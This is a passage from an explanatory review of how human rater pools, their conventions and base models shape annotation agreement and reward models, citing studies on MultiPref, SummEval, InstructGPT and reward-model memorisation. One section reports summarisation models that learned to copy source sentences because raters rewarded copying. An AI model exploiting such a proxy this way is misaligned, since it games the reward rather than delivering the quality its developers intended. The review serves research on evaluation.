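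dₒ = (1 / nRS) × Σᵢ Σᵣ Σₛ D(xᵣᵢ, yₛᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, and R and S are the numbers of labels per item in pools X and Y. The term xᵣᵢ is the label that rater r in pool X gave item i, and yₛᵢ is the label from rater s in pool Y. D is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. (For numerical scores, D is the squared difference.)

The expected disagreement, dₑ, pairs the same labels without regard to which item they belong to, so it estimates how often they would differ by chance:

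dₑ = (1 / n²RS) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵣ Σₛ D(xᵣᵢ, yₛⱼ)

In one version of the matching game, caveats appear in two-thirds of complete answers and one-third of incomplete ones. Pool X looks for caveats and pool Y reads for meaning. Raters from the two pools agree on about 60% of answers, so dₒ is 0.40. Each pool calls half of the answers complete, so labels from unrelated answers differ half the time and dₑ is 0.50. Cross-kappa is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20.

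That figure is low partly because careful reading is hard. Readers make many random errors, which lower their agreement with everyone, including one another. Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by the two pools' inter-rater reliabilities, using a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman devised in 1904:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / (√reliability of X × √reliability of Y)

In the example, the caveat-spotters' kappa is 0.90 and the readers' is 0.40, so the normalised value is 0.20 / √(0.90 × 0.40), or about 0.33. The normalised value would be 1 if both pools applied the same standard and differed only in their random errors. The correlation between caveats and completeness is also about 0.33, so the correction has removed the effect of random errors and left the overlap between the two standards.

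### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues tried the measure on nearly four million judgements of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest watched overlapping sets of short videos and marked which of 30 emotions they saw, or chose "unsure". They all used the same platform and labelling form. Most videos had two raters in each city.

| Label and cities | Agreement within the first city | Agreement within the second city | Agreement between cities | Normalised |
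|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.471 | 0.91 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.449 | 0.636 | −0.034 | −0.06 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.449 | 0.228 | 0.272 | 0.85 |
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.082 | 0.69 |

Raters in Mexico City agreed with raters in Budapest about sadness almost as often as they agreed with each other. For contentment, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly often with others in their own city, but agreement between the two cities was no higher than chance. Wong and colleagues attribute the slightly negative figure for agreement between these cities to estimation error. Kuala Lumpur was the outlier, since its raters also didn't agree with Budapest's about contentment. Even so, its contentment labels would have ranked best of the three cities on inter-rater reliability alone.

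The figures for awe show why the correction matters. Agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was very low, but so was agreement within each city, so most of the disagreement had little to do with location. But the correction becomes unstable when reliability is close to zero. For shame, which raters in Mexico City barely agreed on, it gives an impossible value of 2.15 for the same two cities.

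Kuala Lumpur's raters had the highest internal agreement on all 31 labels, and on many of them they also agreed with raters in the other cities. Their reliability was about 0.74 for both anger and contemplation, but their agreement with the other pools was above 0.5 in each case for anger and only 0.04 for contemplation. Wong and colleagues warn that unusually high agreement in a crowd can be a sign of collusion or oversimplified guidelines, though it can also occur because the raters are very similar people.

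The "unsure" option, meant for when raters couldn't tell what a face expressed, followed the same pattern. Agreement between raters in Mexico City and Budapest was 0.47, while raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another at 0.78 but with the other two groups at only 0.25 and 0.17. The data can't confirm the reason, but a consistent and unusual rule for when to choose "unsure" sounds more like a working habit than a cultural difference of the kind that could easily affect how people interpret a contented face.

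### What a better comparison would hold fixed

The three pools differed in more than their work habits. Their members lived in different cultures and probably spoke different first languages, so "contentment" may have meant slightly different things to them. Their hourly pay averaged $12 in Mexico City, $14 in Kuala Lumpur and $20 in Budapest. They may also have had different trainers. Any of these differences could produce a gap like the one for contentment, and cross-kappa would be the same whichever one caused it.

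A project could separate these causes by recruiting people from one population and randomly assigning them to two pools. Both pools would have the same guidelines, pay and deadlines, but separate team leads and calibration sessions. Both would label one shared set of items in their first week and a new shared set two months later.

Suppose raters are randomly assigned to two pools, and agreement starts at 0.40 both within and between the pools, then changes to 0.60 within each pool and 0.30 between them. Agreement between pools divided by agreement within them would fall from 1 to 0.50. Culture, language and schooling couldn't explain the fall, because random assignment would have balanced them. A third group, recruited the same way but given only the written guidelines, would reveal rules that both pools had learned from a common source, such as a vendor's training course. No published study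 appears to have run this experiment with chatbot raters.

AI judges are a rough substitute for the third group, because they can apply a rubric without attending any meetings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared such judges with human raters on several rubrics, including one for cohesion in learners' essays and one for wordiness in chatbot answers. The judges came closest to the raters when the rubric described something visible in the text. When the meaning of a score seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on knowledge of the essays as a group, every language-model judge missed the raters' scores in the same direction.

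This could be because the raters had conventions that weren't in the rubric. But the judges may also share biases from their own training or be reluctant to give top scores, and the study couldn't separate these explanations.

### Repeating the same task

A gap between rater pools is easier to interpret if we know how much results change when nothing important differs. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) examined nine datasets that researchers had collected more than once.

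In five of them, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the concepts relevant to short news videos. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.25 and 0.44, but it was about as high between repetitions as within them. The share of workers who called a concept relevant also barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.85 between repetitions held three months or more apart. The workers disagreed to a steady degree about a subjective question and had no private standard. Some of the stability may come from people who took part more than once.

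A task on sorting tweets about disasters avoided that problem by recruiting new workers for each of five weekly rounds. Alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, and agreement between rounds was similar. The results show that strangers with the same instructions can reproduce one another's judgements, and that a large gap between two pools needs some explanation beyond ordinary variation. They don't rule out conventions in managed pools, because these workers were on a public platform rather than working for months under one team lead.

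Ratings of the same items can also differ because they were collected at different times. People first rated the similarity of 353 word pairs around 2001, and other researchers repeated the task twice nearly 20 years later. Agreement was 0.53 between the two later rounds, and 0.49 and 0.44 between those rounds and the original. Pairs such as "Maradona" and "football" were rated much less similar in the later rounds, probably because the news had changed rather than because either group had developed its own conventions.

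Inel and colleagues also looked at a fourth group of raters, from many countries, who had labelled the facial expressions. Its agreement across all emotions was 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three city pools. They recommend collecting such data from separate pools of similar people and comparing the results.

### Differences that raters bring with them

Comparing demographic groups gives a sense of how much people differ before any shared training. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) introduced a group association index in *GRASP*, which divides each group's inter-rater reliability by its agreement with everyone outside the group. A value of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, and a higher value means they agree more among themselves.

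To check whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times, without changing the labels, and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a value as extreme. They applied the method to two datasets. In one, 104 Americans judged the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In the other, about 4,300 people from 21 countries judged whether 4,554 social media posts were offensive.

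| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Safety: white men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Safety: Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Offence: North Americans | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Offence: sub-Saharan Africans | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| Offence: over-50s in the Sinosphere | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |

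In safety ratings, neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. White men agreed with one another largely because they called conversations safe about three times as often as unsafe. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so their group membership did not predict their judgments well. Region mattered more in ratings of offensiveness, where six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1.

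Most of these gaps are modest compared with the matching game, where the index for the caveat-spotters would be 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. The groups in the safety data had not trained together, so the gaps between them are not conventions, but a company that hires mainly from one group could get a gap of this size.

The index also goes up when a group is more careful, a weakness that normalised cross-kappa avoids. Suppose a pool and a group of outsiders both read for meaning, but the pool gets 97.5% of labels right and the outsiders get 82%. The pool's kappa would be 0.90 and its agreement with the outsiders 0.61, giving an index of about 1.5. The normalised value would be 1, because both groups apply the same standard. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that further work must separate differences of perspective worth keeping from undesirable ones, such as those due to poor training in a particular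 pool.

### Experts and crowdworkers

SummEval, a test set for automatic summaries, gave both of its rater panels the same instructions, which makes it close to an ideal comparison in that respect. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that one crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, but the experts' average correlated with the crowd's at only 0.01 to 0.07.

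Sixteen programs wrote the summaries. The choice of program explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores and about 1% in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on which news article the summary was about. The crowdworkers may have been reacting to the article instead of judging the summary, but Narayanan doesn't identify the cause or claim that either panel was right.

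The panels also followed different procedures. Crowdworkers scored once, alone, while the experts scored twice and could see one another's first scores in the second round. The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 for the crowd. The second round resembles calibration, so some of the experts' agreement may come from adjusting to their colleagues. Finding out whether the second round also moved them away from the crowd would require comparing the crowd's scores with the experts' first-round scores.

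*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares the preferences of 28 expert readers, all trained in American creative writing programmes, with those of 516 other college-educated readers. Both groups judged pairs of short imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. When the model worked only from a prompt, the experts favoured the human's writing by about eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI's.

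Kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers may still have shared a weak preference. They chose the AI's text in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model. A preference that weak produces little agreement between any two people, but a reward model could learn it from enough choices.

The trained readers may have noticed real faults, since clichés explained part of their dislike of text that software could identify as AI-written. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on an author's complete works, it used fewer clichés, and the trained readers preferred its writing to the human's. Their judgments therefore reflected more than loyalty to human authors, though their taste could still come partly from the workshops they had attended. Trained readers from another literary tradition would make a better comparison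 than the general public.

### Two pools on the same preference pairs

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 preference pairs, allows a similar comparison on chatbot answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has judgements from two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 annotators. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one group called a tie, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

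Jha also compared the verdicts of the creators of MT-Bench, a chatbot test, with those of experts they had recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups disagreed on 30.5%, including 8.5% where they picked opposite winners.

Random error could produce about as many of those reversals even if all the raters had the same standards. Suppose all raters share the same taste and each independently picks the usual favourite 80% of the time. Two raters will both pick the favourite in 64% of cases and both pick the other answer in 4%, so a pair will be unanimous in 68%. Two pairs will both be unanimous in 0.68 × 0.68 = 46% of cases, and they will be unanimous for opposite answers in 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 5%. Reversals would therefore make up 11% of the cases where both pairs are unanimous, slightly more than Jha found.

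The 80% figure is plausible. A rater that consistent would repeat an earlier choice 68% of the time, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same rate when ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. Although the sample was small and the task was different, this result suggests that Jha's figures need a baseline, such as the rate of reversals between two pairs of experts.

Changing the pool did not alter the ranking of the six chatbots in either dataset. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one chatbot would change place if there were ten. He expects reward models to inherit the differences between pools because they train on individual pairs, but he didn't train one. Random reversals would largely cancel out in training, so the effect would depend on whether the experts' preferences differ systematically from the crowd's.

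Three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. Jha first attributed this gap to noise in the labels, but withdrew the explanation because the gap was smaller for the more consistent judges.

### How much raters in one pool disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that rater pools are not uniform. It examines the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another public set of chatbot ratings. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

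Zhang and colleagues then examined a sample of the divided pairs and linked more than 75% of the disagreements to causes such as style or an unclear prompt. A typical prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

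If these annotators had shared a firm rule about length or headings, they would have agreed on many of these pairs. Such variation is probably normal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found more variation in their preferences than in the responses of 21 language models.

The causes of the disagreement are less certain than the disagreement. Three of the researchers assigned causes by reading the answers, agreeing with a kappa of just under 0.6, and didn't ask the annotators why they had made their choices. Even when one answer was much longer than the other, the annotator may have chosen for a reason other than length. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes have no preference, and sometimes have only a weak one that the task itself helps to form. Some choices that look like personal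 taste could therefore be close to guesses.

Frequent disagreement doesn't rule out a weak convention either. A three-point preference for closing caveats, like the one in the averaging example, would hardly affect kappa. Developers may also remove evidence of disagreement before releasing their data. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the items on which annotators differed most, so the annotators appeared to agree more than they did.

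Training can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models strongly favoured one answer whether annotators agreed or split. They tested whether the gap between two answers' rewards could identify the pairs that divided annotators. On a scale where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each answer scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

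## Experiments on what trained models take from their raters

A reward model trained on the choices of one pool of raters may learn what makes an answer good, how that pool in particular judges answers, or some of each. New labels from the same pool can't show which it has learned, so researchers have tested models on labels from people who didn't contribute to the training data.

### Models that recognised the annotator

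An early test used question-answering models rather than reward models. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained the language model BERT on three datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the examples, and a few people had written most of them. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

The researchers first labeled each example with a code that identified its writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger collection of sentence pairs. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, it rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that increase could be due to chance.

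They then removed the codes and trained BERT to guess who had written each example. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right (1 is perfect). F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for the five most prolific of MNLI's 380 contributors.

Finally, Geva and colleagues trained BERT on examples from some writers and tested it on examples from others. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than for random selections of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether the unseen writers had just written harder examples, they moved up to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on both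 question datasets but hardly changed on MNLI. The rise means that, on the question datasets, the model had mainly lacked exposure to that person's writing.

These people wrote the examples, and a written question reveals far more about its author than a choice between two answers reveals about a rater, so a reward model would probably be less able to identify individual raters. Still, the experiment shows that a test set can overstate a model's performance if the same people produced both the test set and the training data.

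### A summariser that learned to copy

Raters who only judge text can also pass on their habits. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI used 60,000 judgements per task to train models that summarised Reddit posts and news articles. The models copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. They preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the trained model's by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

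The researchers offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind. Those from the copying models were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 11 and 20 for models that copied much less because they had first trained on human-written summaries.

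But accuracy doesn't explain why raters so rarely chose the summaries that people had written. The second explanation is that some raters mainly checked for copying, since this let them get through work faster. OpenAI was collecting labels while the model trained, which made quality control harder, and it didn't notice the habit in time. The researchers described the result as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what raters evaluated.

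This is one of the clearest public cases of a rater habit turning up in a model's output, though the evidence for the habit is indirect. Nothing shows that raters learned the shortcut from one another, so it doesn't qualify as an in-group convention. Each rater could have discovered it alone, and any other group working at the same speed might have too. Researchers and raters picked the same one of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, while researchers agreed among themselves about 60% of the time. Either different standards or carelessness would produce such a gap.

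The starting model also made a large difference. The models first trained on human-written summaries went through the same kind of human feedback but copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news. Someone who looked only at those models might have missed the raters' habit.

### Testing a reward model on new raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI checked whether its reward models had learned the tastes of particular raters. It split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out raters 69.6%.

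A gap of 2.8 points suggests that the models learned little that was specific to individual raters. It is almost no evidence about whether they learned a convention shared by the whole pool, because all five groups had gone through the same onboarding and asked the researchers questions in the same chat room. Whatever the raters learned there would help a model predict the left-out group too.

Suppose that in 20% of the test pairs, the two answers are equally good except that one ends with a caveat. Raters in the pool pick the caveat 80% of the time, and outsiders pick it 50% of the time. The reward model has learned to favour caveats. On all the other pairs, it predicts everyone's choices 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then:

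Left-out raters from the pool: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 72%

Outsiders: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 66%

Splitting this pool into five groups would show no gap, because raters in every group like caveats. The six-point difference appears only when outsiders judge the same pairs.

OpenAI also hired a second set of raters, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and supplied no training data. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as strongly as the original raters did. This is better evidence that the training worked for people outside the pool. But InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that the original raters chose its answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and two groups can agree about a difference that large while still disagreeing about caveats. The published accuracy figures for the reward models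 come from the five original groups, so they don't show whether the second set of raters would agree with the first about caveats.

### Measuring what a reward model memorises

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at single preference pairs. They measured how much a reward model's prediction for a pair depends on whether the pair was in its training data, a quantity known as counterfactual memorisation:

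memorisation = (average probability of the user's choice, from models that trained on the pair) − (average probability of that choice, from models that did not)

For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the data. They put all of each user's pairs into the training data of 20 models and left them out of the other five, so a model that wasn't trained on a given pair wasn't trained on anything else from that user either.

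Suppose a user prefers a one-line answer to a long one. If the 20 models trained on this choice give it an average probability of 0.90, and the other five give it 0.35, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.55. The models could get this pair right only by memorising it. If a user prefers a useful answer to a refusal, the two averages might be 0.97 and 0.95. The score is then 0.02, because the models could predict the choice without training on the pair.

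The researchers used two public datasets in which people chatted with AI models and judged the answers to their own prompts. In PRISM, about 1,400 users in 38 countries scored answers from 21 chatbots. Community Alignment comes from the same project as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The researchers used its English-language part, in which about 770 users in India and the United States picked the best of four answers from a single model.

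To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each one by the differences between its two answers, such as length and politeness, and by facts about the user. They trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation score from this description, then used a standard method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the features. The average size of each contribution shows how much a feature mattered:

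| Feature | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote each answer | 0.45 | (only one chatbot) |
| How strongly people preferred the winner | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the identity of the chatbot mattered most. The reward models' input didn't identify the chatbot that wrote each answer, but they learned to give higher scores to the styles of chatbots that users generally liked. They predicted poorly in cases where a user outside the training data chose an answer from an unpopular chatbot, and much better in such cases when they had trained on the choice. Similarly, the models predicted that the longer and more complex answer would win, and they had to memorise the cases where it lost.

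The models also memorised pairs in which one answer was the clear favourite. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and reserve memorisation for close calls. For PRISM, the training formula may have caused part of this result, because it took account of how far apart the user had scored the two answers. The formula for Community Alignment didn't, but preference strength was still the most important feature there.

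Memorisation scores would not reveal a convention that a whole pool shares. If nearly all users favoured closing caveats, models would predict a user's preference for them correctly whether or not they had trained on that user's data, so the score would be close to zero. A high score marks people or pairs that depart from the dataset's usual pattern, so this method is better at finding a minority's habits than a majority's.

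### A trace of the second recruitment wave

Users with no more than a secondary education were the one minority that stood out in Community Alignment. When users' choices were not in the training data, the reward models predicted this group's choices much less well than those of other users. After training on the group's choices, the models still predicted them less well, but the difference was smaller. This gave the group a high memorisation score, and no other user characteristic mattered as much.

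This group made up about 14% of users and, unlike the others, almost all of its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment that aimed to bring in people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in their command of English or the topics they discussed. They conclude that the models had memorised something about this group, which the models could only have inferred from its prompts and choices.

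The finding shows that how a project recruits people can affect its reward model even when the training data contain no information about recruitment. It is weaker evidence that members of the second wave shared a standard of their own, because each model had trained on about four-fifths of these users and still predicted the remaining fifth badly. If the group had a strong common rule that the models could learn, that training should have improved the predictions.

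Random choices would produce the same pattern. If some people hurry and pick answers almost at random, a model can predict choices it hasn't seen only about 50% of the time. If it sees the choices in training, it can memorise many of them and reach, say, 80%, which is a high memorisation score even though there is no rule to learn. These users may also have shared a standard, but the models couldn't detect from a new prompt that it applied, so they followed the majority's preferences.

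To separate these explanations, researchers could train one reward model on data from the first wave and another on an equal amount from the second, then test both on second-wave raters left out of training. If the second model did better, members of that wave would have something in common. But recruitment and education overlap so closely in this dataset that the experiment couldn't show which was responsible.

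The study also used small models, with about a billion parameters, and trained them for three passes over the data to bring out memorisation, although they were most accurate after one. Reward models in normal use probably do less of this kind of memorising. But the researchers adjusted only about 2% of the parameters, which tends to reduce memorisation, and a model three times as large gave very similar results on PRISM. They describe all their findings as associations rather than causal effects.

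### How raters and reward models weigh principles

Conventions can also determine how raters choose when two good aims conflict. Suppose someone with a headache asks a chatbot for help, and one answer recommends aspirin while another recommends seeing a doctor. The first answer is more helpful, but the second better follows the principle of referring users to experts. Guidelines often include both principles without ranking them, so raters have to rank them themselves.

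Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, worked out these rankings for two public datasets of safety preference pairs, from Anthropic and Peking University (PKU). They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair followed each principle better, if either did. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different answers. For these pairs, they recorded which principle the rater's choice supported. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to give each principle a weight, just as a reward model gives each answer a score, and ranked the principles by weight.

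To compare two judges, the researchers counted the pairs of principles that the judges ranked in opposite orders. Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs, so a difference of 14% means about 30 reversals. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of them.

| Judge compared with the human raters | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model trained on the same dataset | 14.3% | 15.9% |
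| Mistral reward model trained on the same dataset | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

Reward models trained only on a dataset's own pairs matched its raters fairly closely. The most downloaded reward models, which had also trained on other data, matched them less closely. This is what one would expect if reward models learn how a pool of raters settles conflicts. The reward models' margins of error are around four to six points, so the difference between Llama and Mistral on the Anthropic data may be due to chance.

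The researchers also looked at cases where all the principles that weren't neutral favored the same response, and counted how often a judge chose the other one. In the Anthropic data, human raters did so in 28.9% of these cases, and the reward models trained on their choices did so in about 22%. Some of the raters' departures were probably random errors that cancelled out in training. The rest could reflect a habit that the models learned, or mistakes by GPT-4o, which decided which response each principle favored. GPT-4o itself almost never went against the principles, because its choices were compared with its own verdicts.

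Buyl and colleagues then used their reward models to train two chatbots and found that the chatbots ranked the principles very differently from the raters. On the Anthropic data, the Llama chatbot's ranking differed from the raters' by 71% after training, compared with 69% before. They conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to pass the raters' priorities on to a chatbot. But they tested the chatbots by asking which of two answers was better and didn't examine what the chatbots wrote. About two-thirds of the time, the Llama chatbot rejected the answer that the principles favoured, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it handled the question badly.

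None of this shows that the raters' priorities were conventions. In the Anthropic data, they put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty near the top, but most people asked to judge harm might do the same. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Identifying the priorities that raters brought with them would require comparing them with people outside the group.

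### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model's preferences may also come from its base model, the language model that developers adapted to make it, and have nothing to do with raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that the choice of base model has a lasting effect on the reward model.

Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every one-word answer in the models' vocabularies. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same preference data.

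The new study tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question. It used two word lists compiled by psychologists, one for "agency" (individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability") and one for "communion" (relationships, such as "family" and "friends"). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the words reflect values. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

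The difference was already present in the base models, which had learned only from text. Llama was more likely than Gemma to produce agency words in answer to the same questions, in both the base and the instruction-following versions. Meta and Google had already trained the instruction-following versions on people's preferences, so a difference that appeared only in those versions might have come from the companies' own raters.

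Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical settings to see whether preference data could remove the difference. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. More data helped, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together. Models built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Changing the source of the preference data had little effect.

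The base model is the main alternative to the raters as an explanation for a reward model's odd preferences. If a company finds that its reward model gives higher scores to responses that end with caveats, it can't assume that its raters caused this, since a reward model built from another base model and trained on the same labels might not have the preference. Even a small preference from either source matters, because training a chatbot against the reward model can amplify it.

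The rival explanation is probably weaker for conventions that raters apply every day. Few preference pairs depend on whether freedom is greater than love, so the data may have done little to change the models' leanings on that question. Raters who judge thousands of answers with and without caveats supply much more evidence about caveats, which should override a base model's leaning sooner. This is a guess, because the study covered only one-word answers and two kinds of values, and its own reward models had only two or three billion parameters.

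### Separating the raters from the base model

Researchers would need to combine several rater pools with several base models to tell the two sources apart. The labels could come from the randomised comparison of separately managed pools and a group of outsiders, if everyone judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers would then train a reward model several times for each combination of labels and base model, to allow for chance.

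Each reward model would score matched answers that differ only in whether they end with a caveat. Suppose these are the average bonuses for the caveat:

| Source of the labels | Base model 1 | Base model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Pool A | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Pool B | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Replacing the outsiders' labels with Pool A's adds 0.30 to the bonus with either base model, so Pool A has a convention and the reward models have learned it. Replacing base model 1 with base model 2 adds 0.20, whoever supplied the labels. A company that had only Pool B and base model 2 would see a bonus of 0.20 and might retrain its raters unnecessarily, because the bonus came from the base model. The two sources could also interact. If Pool A's labels added 0.30 with one base model and 0.60 with the other, the model with the larger increase would be strengthening the convention.

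The same reward models could also predict the choices of new raters. Write A→B for the accuracy of a model that trained on Pool A when it predicts people in Pool B. The advantage of training on a person's own pool is:

(A→A − A→B) + (B→B − B→A)

In the earlier example, where Pool A likes caveats and Pool B is indifferent to them, the first bracket is 72 − 66 = 6 points. A model trained on Pool B would learn no preference about caveats and would score 66% on both pools, so the second bracket is zero and the total is 6. If the pools instead had the same standard but Pool B's members were more careless, both models would predict Pool B less accurately. The brackets would then be 72 − 66 and 66 − 72, which add up to zero, so the formula distinguishes a difference in standards from a difference in noise.

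Given the studies above, all pools of raters must judge answers from the same mix of chatbots, because reward models learn to favour particular chatbots' styles. The base models should also be trained only on text, with no training on ratings, because otherwise they will already have learned the preferences of their makers' raters.

No published study appears to have done all this. Christian and colleagues combined two base models with two sets of preference data, but the sets contained different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters. MultiPref, a public dataset in which experts and crowdworkers judged the same answers, would allow an easy first attempt. The two groups differed in education as well as jobs, however, so a gap between them would not prove a convention. MultiPref also has only about a tenth as many pairs as it took for the Llama and Gemma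 reward models to converge, so the base model's influence would probably be strong.

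## Verbal habits of deployed chatbots traced back to feedback

Chatbots often repeat a word or phrase until users notice it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the passage needs to communicate. Two of the best-documented cases are the word "delve" in ChatGPT's academic prose and the mentions of goblins in later OpenAI models. People have blamed raters for the first, while OpenAI traced the second to one of its own reward signals. Tics like these are easy to count, but the counts provide little evidence of how they arose.

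### The "delve" conjecture

In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times by early 2024. That April the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing, and Nigerians objected on social media. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, links the dispute to a theory from the journalist Alex Hern. AI companies often outsource rating to countries such as Nigeria, where many people speak excellent English and wages are low. If "delve" is more common in Nigerian formal English, raters there might favour answers that contain it, and the chatbot would learn to use it.

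Even if Hern is right, "delve" would not be an in-group convention, because educated Nigerians who had never rated anything would share the raters' taste for it.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to explain why ChatGPT overuses certain words. Juzek and Ward looked for words that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". They also had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones and looked for words it used more often than the human authors did. Twenty-one words met both tests, including "delves", "intricate", "underscore" and "showcasing".

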